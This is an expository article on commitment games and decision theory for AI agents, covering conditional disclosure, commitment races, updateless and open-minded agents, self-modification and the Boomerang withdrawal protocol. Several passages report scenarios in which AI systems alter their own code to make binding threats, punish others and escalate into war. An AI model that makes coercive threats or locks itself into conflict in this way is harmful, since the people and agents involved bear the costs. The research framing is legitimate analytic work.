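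In their general theorem, DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that the equilibrium payoffs of the game with devices are exactly those that are feasible and *interim individually rational*. Payoffs are interim individually rational if every type of every player expects at least as much as it could get if the others, without revealing their types to it, kept its payoff as low as they could. The equilibrium payoffs include those of every efficient outcome that is individually rational in this sense.

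To support such an outcome, all players submit devices that disclose their types to matching devices and carry out the agreed actions. If one player submits anything else, the other devices punish it and withhold their players' types, since a player that knew those types might be able to avoid some of the harm. No type of that player gains, because each type expects at least as much from the agreement as from the punishment. Conversely, no equilibrium can give a type less than this minimum, because it could submit a device that ignored the others and took a better action.

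The theorem extends a result in Forges's *A folk theorem for Bayesian games with commitment* (2013). In Forges's model, players can make conditional commitments after learning their types, but they cannot prove what those types are. The equilibrium payoffs must therefore also be *incentive compatible*, meaning that no player would gain by claiming a different type.

In Chicken with a tough type, for example, the players might agree that the tough type wins and that both players swerve otherwise. The ordinary type would get 7 instead of 6 by claiming to be tough, so Forges's theorem rules this agreement out, but conditional disclosure allows it. The players could also avoid crashes without disclosure by agreeing to swerve whatever the player's type. But in the example of the two countries, no single offer works for both types.

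Players may also withhold information when disclosing it would expose no weakness. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an auction in which two firms both pay their bids, whoever wins. Each firm privately values the prize at v, which is equally likely to be any amount between 0 and 1. In one equilibrium, neither firm discloses its value, and each bids v²/2 and expects a profit of v²/2. With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower value could bid nothing and the other could bid a token amount. Each would then expect a profit of nearly v², almost twice as much.

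Being updateless gives a player no advantage in choosing a device, because the other devices, once in place, respond only to the device the player submits, not to the ones it would have submitted as other types. The earlier proof therefore applies, and choosing a device for each type in advance gives the same result as choosing after learning one's type. This would change if opponents could see the player's whole policy for choosing devices.

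The theorem makes the demanding assumptions that players share a common prior, can verify each other's disclosures, and can read each other's devices. Its devices also cooperate only with an exact set of counterparts. DiGiovanni and Clifton relax this last requirement with programs that simulate each other, extending Oesterheld's approach to program equilibrium. However, a player may then gain slightly by switching to another program. If the programs cooperate unconditionally with 1 percent probability and the highest payoff is 7, the bound on this gain is about 0.14.

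Sharing source code may itself reveal the private information that the program was supposed to protect. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest keeping the strategy and the information in separate modules. Alternatively, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies would read each other's code and report only the programs' decisions. The box would delete its contents if a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's program had withheld. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that neither current AI systems nor human institutions have the necessary transparency and ability to commit.

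Even with these abilities, players could still crash if their devices were written for different agreements, as mismatched programs can.

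## When to commit, and whether to revise

Players write devices for different agreements because each commits to its device before knowing the other's. Waiting would prevent the clash, but a player who waits may learn that the other has committed to winning, in which case the waiting player's best reply is to yield. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The "Commitment Races" problem*, argues that this risk can push both players to commit before they have thought enough about what to commit to.

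### The argument for a race

The argument concerns agents that choose actions entirely by their expected consequences. Kokotajlo calls them consequentialists in a narrow sense. They don't care how their options came about, even if someone's malice has put them in a bad position. He describes them as both bullies and cowards, because they threaten anyone they expect to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves unless they think this will invite many more.

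The race follows from a few premises:

1. A consequentialist adapts to any commitment it has learned of by the time it chooses.
2. A player can therefore shape what others do by making a commitment that they will learn of, and it gains by doing so before it learns of theirs.
3. Thinking further can reveal the others' commitments, because an agent can sometimes work out what another will do just by reasoning about it.
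4. Each player therefore has a reason to commit sooner than it would if it cared only about making a good commitment.
5. If both commit in ignorance of each other, their commitments may be incompatible, and neither can back out.

Players also want to avoid mistakes, so they won't stop thinking altogether. Kokotajlo compares their situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns. On each turn, a player can either pass, which makes the total prize grow, or end the game and take the larger share. Both gain if they pass many times, but each does best to stop just before the other would.

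A version of Chicken has the same structure. Suppose each player can think for up to ten steps before committing to go straight. Each step improves the commitment, so winning is worth 6 to a player who doesn't think and 7 to one who takes all ten steps. Whoever commits earlier wins, and the other learns of this and swerves, which is worth 2. If they commit at the same step, they crash. Against a player who plans to commit after ten steps, it is best to commit after nine, which is worth 6.9. But the other would then do better to commit after eight. In every equilibrium where neither player randomises, one player commits without thinking and the other plans to commit after one step. The winner gets 6 and the loser still gets 2.

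These are steps of reasoning, and Kokotajlo's "first" and "later" also refer to the order of reasoning, not clock time, as in Demski's logical time. For example, the predictor that Alice faced moves before she does in clock time, but her commitment comes first in the order of reasoning because the predictor has already foreseen it. Each agent learns about others in its own sequence of thoughts, so two agents can each be first in their own sequence, which is how they crash.

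Kokotajlo compares becoming updateless to making many commitments at once, so he thinks consequentialists have a strong incentive to do it early. A reader of Soto's 2024 essay objected that updateless agents can't race to commit, because each is only discovering what its decision was always going to be. Soto replied that neither agent knows its decision while it is still reasoning, so an agent that believes settling on an action will affect what the other concludes has a reason to settle before thinking about the other any further.

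In Kokotajlo's example of the harm, two advanced AI systems want only to avoid exploitation. Both think about commitment races for a while, then modify themselves to resist and heavily punish bullies. One treats any demand for more than the *Nash bargaining solution* as bullying. That solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The other uses the *Kalai–Smorodinsky solution*, which gives each player the same fraction of the most that player could gain. Many years later they meet, learn about each other, and are locked into war.

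In ordinary Chicken, the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions both give each player 6, because the game is symmetric. Suppose that winning pays player A 9 instead of 7, and that the players can use a shared random draw. With payoffs measured relative to a crash, the Nash solution still gives each player 6, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives A about 6.63 and B about 5.16, each about 74 percent of the most that player could get. If A insists on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution and B on the Nash solution, each regards the other's demand as bullying. They crash and each loses more than 5, although the two solutions differ by less than 1 for either player.

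Kokotajlo argues that even if threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people, they may be more common among AI systems. He says an AI system could bind itself just by altering its code, and its commitments would be more credible. It might also be harder to retaliate against and less concerned about its reputation. People can seldom commit themselves so firmly. When Kokotajlo first heard of updatelessness, he resolved to be updateless from then on, and he is now glad that he couldn't make the resolution binding. He holds his claims weakly and isn't certain that commitment races will be a serious problem.

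### Whether sensible agents would race

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a similar competition in 1984, among people who can't hide their dispositions and never do what they believe will be worse for them. A known *threat-fulfiller*, someone who always carries out threats, could force the others to serve them. Parfit's remedy was to become a known *threat-ignorer*, whom nobody would gain by threatening. In his example, a slave on a desert island frees himself from a master who controls a bomb by becoming a threat-ignorer. The master later forgets this, repeats the threat to get a coconut, and blows them both up when the former slave ignores it. Parfit held that it was rational to acquire the disposition but irrational to ignore that last threat. An updateless agent doesn't make this distinction, because it judges the refusal as part of the policy.

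Yudkowsky thinks that agents would have to be foolish, in some sense, to end up in a commitment race. In his view, a rational agent never needs to fear information, because its policy can include a reply that leaves others no reason to commit against it. Suppose someone demands 6 out of 10 from an agent that considers 5 fair. The agent accepts with a probability slightly below 5/6, so the demander gets slightly less than 5 on average, however early they committed. The partial resistance described earlier also removes the incentive to commit in Chicken.

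Kokotajlo agreed that an agent like this would probably handle races well. But it isn't a consequentialist in his sense, because it sometimes refuses when accepting would leave it better off. He worried that people might build AI systems on standard theories of rationality, which recommend the best reply, or that a system might get caught in a race before it was wise enough to reason differently.

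A player that wants to resist exploitation also has to commit early, before it learns that the other player has committed, because yielding looks better afterwards. Kokotajlo noted that this gives it the same reason to hurry as a player that wants to exploit. Soto added that an opponent could punish any idea of fairness that differed from its own, hoping that the resisting player would adopt the opponent's idea. Yudkowsky replied that his kind of agent wouldn't give in to this. Soto accepted that one could build such an agent but asked why most agents would turn out that way, since refusing a stubborn opponent leaves both sides worse off.

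Wei Dai, who has thought about the problem on and off since 2009, was less sure than Yudkowsky that a good solution exists even in theory. He didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory. Yudkowsky agreed there is a basic structural problem he doesn't know how to solve, and said he had only been describing properties that a solution would need.

They also disagree about how much intelligence helps. Soto points out that becoming more capable makes it easier to beat a human at Go, but not to beat a copy of oneself. He thinks reaching an efficient agreement is like playing a copy, because more capable players find better ways to coordinate but also cleverer ways to get a little more for themselves. Kokotajlo is more hopeful. He thinks that if many agents have some defence against exploitation, early threats will mostly lead to fights, and an agent that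 understands this has a reason to stop being a consequentialist.

### Ignoring observations but accepting calculations

One compromise is to be updateless about observations but to accept the results of one's own calculations. A reader who suggested this to Soto argued that such an agent would never have a reason to avoid thinking clearly. The agent would still pay Omega after seeing a coin land heads, but it would refuse if the bet had been on the trillionth digit of pi and it had calculated that it lost. The reader accepted this because such bets seemed likely to be rare.

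Soto objected that two agents might classify the same information differently, since philosophers such as W. V. Quine have argued that there is no sharp line between truths of logic and truths about the world. He was willing to suppose that all the agents that matter happen to draw the line in the same place, and was more worried that other agents wouldn't adopt the compromise. In Chicken, a player that accepts every calculation may work out that the other's program goes straight, and so swerve and get 2. Two players who both follow the compromise don't have this problem, but either could gain by abandoning it and committing first, so the choice between accepting and ignoring calculations is another game of Chicken.

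The reader suggested that an agent could make up for this weakness by making a commitment when necessary, perhaps by building another agent. Soto replied that it would have to do so before it had thought much about anything, so the commitment might be a bad one. He gave a similar answer to the idea of learning everything and then deciding which information to use. If that decision depends on everything the agent has learned, other agents can exploit the dependence. If it doesn't, the agent is following its prior.

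An agent that is also updateless about logic has to rely on the beliefs it had before it did its calculations. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) point out in *Understanding Trust* that a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost anything. A policy that looks best under those beliefs may be close to arbitrary.

Demski and colleagues want an agent to act on what it learns unless it has a good reason not to. They illustrate this with a variant of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for 10 on heads and may pay 100 on tails. The coin may be biased, with every degree of bias equally likely, and the agent sees some practice tosses first. Suppose Omega pays on tails only if the agent would have handed over the 10 on heads after seeing those same practice tosses. The agent should then use them to estimate the chance of heads, and pay if it is below 10/11. If Omega instead considers all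 the practice tosses the agent might have seen, and pays with a probability equal to the agent's overall chance of handing over the money, the agent should pay regardless of which tosses it saw. An agent that compares whole policies from its prior does the right thing in both cases, because it ignores the practice tosses only when Omega's payment doesn't depend on which ones it actually saw.

Demski and colleagues want agents to treat calculations in the same way, but they haven't worked out how. A coin toss is a distinct observation, while an agent that thinks for longer gradually changes many beliefs at once. They therefore count the agent's entire state of belief as its observation. But a statement listing all those beliefs is far longer than any statement the agent has assigned a probability to. An unpublished construction by Sam Eisenstat solves this problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture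 that a few further conditions would give a workable theory.

### Committing before looking

*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, an April 2025 post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that an agent can think for as long as it likes about what to commit to, provided that it meets two deadlines. It must commit before it simulates the other agent, and before it has used so much computing power that others can no longer simulate it to find out what it has committed to. Both agents can therefore think carefully about which demands are likely to be compatible.

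Kokotajlo has similarly suggested that an agent could keep thinking about most things while avoiding the question of what hostile opponents might do. A commenter on his 2019 post proposed wearing a blindfold in ordinary Chicken. If a driver can't see whether the other has thrown away the steering wheel, the other gains nothing by throwing it away. But this deters the other driver only if they know about the blindfold. Kokotajlo replied that two drivers could still crash if each thought the other probably wasn't wearing one.

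The 2025 post also proposes a way to keep small mistakes from becoming disasters. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie, and they start with half each. Each agent destroys whatever the other has above 49 percent, then destroys another half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51. Each ends up with 47 percent. Without the second penalty, an agent could demand 70 percent at no risk to itself, because the other would never cut its share below 49.

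Larger mistakes would lose the agents much more. If both demanded 60 percent under the same rule, each would get 20 percent, and if both demanded two thirds, each would get nothing. The post relies on superintelligent agents to make demands that nearly match.

Within days, the post's author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its policy and yield to anyone who committed before finding out whether it had this exception. In Chicken, the exception gets it 2 instead of 0 against such players. It also doesn't encourage anyone to commit, because it applies only to players who committed without knowing about it. But if most agents reason this way, players who commit blindly will win, and the commitment race resumes. Always swerving had a similar advantage over punishing in the four-policy game. The author still thinks the method might stop small overlaps between demands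 from escalating.

A commenter answered that refusing to yield punishes the other agent's earlier decision to become unyielding, which makes such decisions rarer. The author had thought this couldn't work on an agent too simple to simulate the refusal, but came to think that a simple agent might be able to imagine some of the basic reasoning behind a complex agent's refusal, and that this could be enough to influence it.

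An agent takes a risk when it assumes that others reason as it does. A commenter on Chan's (2025) research note *Evaluating Prediction in Acausal Mixed-Motive Settings* took the note as evidence that some language models are inclined towards superrational reasoning. The commenter warned that other models might exploit a model that simply expected them to reason similarly and cooperate.

### An unforeseen kind of opponent

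An agent that commits early may have overlooked something important, such as opponents that never yield. Macé and colleagues ask what an updateless agent should do when it becomes aware of a possibility it had never conceived of. A *closed-minded* updateless agent ignores the discovery and keeps to its plan. An *open-minded* one works out what prior it should have had at the start, given everything it is now aware of. It then follows the policy that would have been best under that prior, among those consistent with its past actions.

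Suppose Alice, in her game of Chicken against a predictor, has thought only of normal predictors, which give the best reply to her policy. She plans to go straight whatever she sees, and she expects the predictor to swerve. It goes straight instead, and it then occurs to her for the first time that some predictors are crazy and go straight regardless of her policy.

If Alice updated on what she saw, she would conclude that this predictor was crazy. An open-minded Alice instead asks how likely crazy predictors would have seemed before the game if she had thought of them. With the payoffs used here, if her answer is 50 percent, her plan is worth 3.5 and yielding is worth 2, so she keeps to the plan and crashes. At 80 percent, her plan is worth only 1.4, so she swerves.

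A normal predictor can take advantage of this. If it foresees that Alice will swerve once she has thought of crazy predictors, it can make her think of them by going straight. Macé and colleagues call an agent *exploitable* if an opponent's best policy is to make it aware of something, and the agent then gets less from that opponent than its original policy would have earned. When Alice's revised prior puts crazy predictors at 80 percent, her two options have these payoffs:

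| Alice's response when the predictor goes straight | Normal predictor | Crazy predictor | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Go straight** | 7 | 0 | 1.4 |
| **Swerve** | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Going straight is the only way to avoid exploitation, and swerving is the only way to get the best average under her revised prior. No policy in the table does both. (The randomised policies described earlier would raise her average, but the example leaves them out.)

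Macé and colleagues also define an agent that revises its policy unless this would make it exploitable. In this game, it behaves like a closed-minded agent. They prefer the agent that always revises, because they think the alternative puts too much weight on avoiding exploitation. If Alice had known about crazy predictors from the start and had assigned them the same 80 percent probability, she would have planned to swerve, and normal predictors would have gone straight against her anyway, so by that standard she loses nothing by being open-minded.

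Another problem with closed-mindedness is that an agent might discover a rule that makes its planned action impossible, and its plan would then give it no guidance. The agent could follow the closest available policy or be open-minded only in such cases.

Much depends on how an open-minded agent chooses its revised prior. One popular rule, *reverse Bayesianism*, preserves the ratios between the probabilities of possibilities the agent had already considered. If Alice had thought skilled predictors nine times as likely as clumsy ones, she would still think so after adding crazy ones. But the rule doesn't determine how likely crazy predictors are, which is what she needs to know. Critics also object that discovering a new possibility can be evidence about the old ones.

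Kokotajlo objected that open-mindedness would leave agents racing to shape each other's revised priors. An agent could commit to a threat that others had never considered. When the others learned of it, they might give such threats a substantial prior probability and conclude that they should have planned to give in. He accepted that priors are probably harder to influence than ordinary beliefs, since a threat that an agent had already considered wouldn't change its prior.

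The reply was that opponents can gain in this way only by making an agent aware of things it would have wanted to know from the start. This is convincing if the agent's revised probabilities don't depend on who raised the possibility or why. Suppose that Alice, thinking calmly before the game, would have given crazy predictors a probability of 20 percent and kept to her plan, which would have been worth 5.6. If seeing the predictor go straight made her settle on 80 percent instead, the predictor would have won by distorting her prior, and the reply wouldn't cover that case.

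An open-minded agent might also want to make itself closed-minded. Macé and colleagues suggest that other agents may find a closed-minded policy easier to simulate, which would make it a more effective commitment. The incentive to commit early would then favour the agents that are worst at correcting their mistakes.

### Agents that keep their decision rule

Demski and colleagues study when an agent would want to change how it makes decisions. They say a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with them isn't motivated to change them. Causal decision theory doesn't tile in Newcomb's problem, because an agent that follows it would do better to switch to another theory beforehand.

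Their simplest theorem concerns version 1.1 of updateless decision theory, which chooses a whole policy at once. They assume the world is *fair*, meaning that a policy's expected payoff depends only on the behaviour it produces. For any policy that involves self-modification, another policy produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, a robot could pretend to rewire its circuits and then act as if it had. In a fair world the two policies have the same expected payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

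In Chicken, this means that if the opponent already knows an updateless player's policy, the player gains nothing by making itself unable to swerve. But an opponent might read the player's code, swerve if it contains only an instruction to go straight, and go straight otherwise. Against this opponent, a player that deleted the rest of its code would get 7, while one that went straight after careful reasoning would get 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because the opponent responds to how the player thinks as well as what it does.

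Demski and colleagues are not very satisfied with the theorem, because an agent that chooses everything in one calculation never has to trust its later decisions. Realistic agents have to do new work when they face a new situation, and they can't predict exactly what they will decide. Version 1.0 suits such agents better because it chooses one action at a time, but it can fail to coordinate with itself, which would give it a reason to turn itself into version 1.1.

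A second theorem rules out these failures by assuming that if a whole policy is at least as good as the agent's own, each action in that policy also looks at least as good as the agent's own action. Under this assumption and fairness, an agent using version 1.0 never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because they assumed that it believes its decisions are good.

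In Demski and colleagues' third theorem, the agent knows that it will follow version 1.0 but doesn't know which actions it will choose. The conclusion is the same, but the conditions are demanding. Each modification can change the agent's response to only one observation and can't force further modifications. The agent must also expect its future choice to be at least as valuable as if it already knew what that choice would be. They compare this to knowing how good one's next chess move will be before knowing what it is. They describe all these results as mathematical sketches.

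An agent can see no reason beforehand to change its decision rule and still do badly against another player. The theorems compare policies by the agent's own expectations, which may be wrong. For example, two overconfident players can both commit and crash.

### Commitments that players can withdraw

Another approach lets players commit early but gives them time to reconsider. Under a proposed protocol called Boomerang, each commitment becomes binding only after a fixed delay. A shared system, such as a blockchain or an international body, records when each player commits. Before the delay ends, the player submits a sealed decision to keep or withdraw the commitment, then unseals it after the delay. To stop players from revealing their decisions early, the protocol lets anyone who learns a sealed decision cancel that player's commitment. A decision can depend on another player's decision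 only if the other player's delay ends first.

Suppose Alice commits to going straight one second before Bob does, and a player who withdraws will swerve. Only Bob can make his decision to keep or withdraw his commitment depend on the other player's decision. With the payoffs used here, he does best to withdraw if Alice keeps her commitment, which gets him 2, and to keep his own if she withdraws, which gets him 7. If Alice expects this, she keeps her commitment and wins. In ordinary Chicken, two players who had both thrown away their steering wheels would crash.

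Bob could still decide to keep his commitment whatever Alice does, hoping that she will be too frightened to keep hers. This is also an equilibrium, since Alice would withdraw her commitment if she expected it. The sealed decisions make it harder for Bob to convince her, but a reputation for ruthlessness could help him. He could also announce his decision publicly and pay a trusted intermediary to seal and submit it. The proposal has no firm solution to either problem.

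The delay also gives players time to find a better outcome than the one they rushed into. Another rule lets Alice make her decision depend on a later commitment by Bob, if he permits it. Suppose they can transfer payoffs like money. Bob could offer to swerve and pay Alice 2 if she swerves too. Alice would get 8 instead of 7, and Bob would get 4 instead of 2. Alice can safely withdraw her commitment because the withdrawal takes effect only if Bob's offer becomes binding.

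Committing first is still an advantage under the protocol, but the race to do so is meant to be confined to the opening moments, so that nothing afterwards depends on speed. Players must also find it easier to commit within the system than outside it, which is the hardest requirement to meet, according to the proposal. The system's records can order commitments by clock time, but not by the order in which agents reasoned about each other. An updateless player could choose a policy of never withdrawing before it thinks about its opponent, and then join the system.
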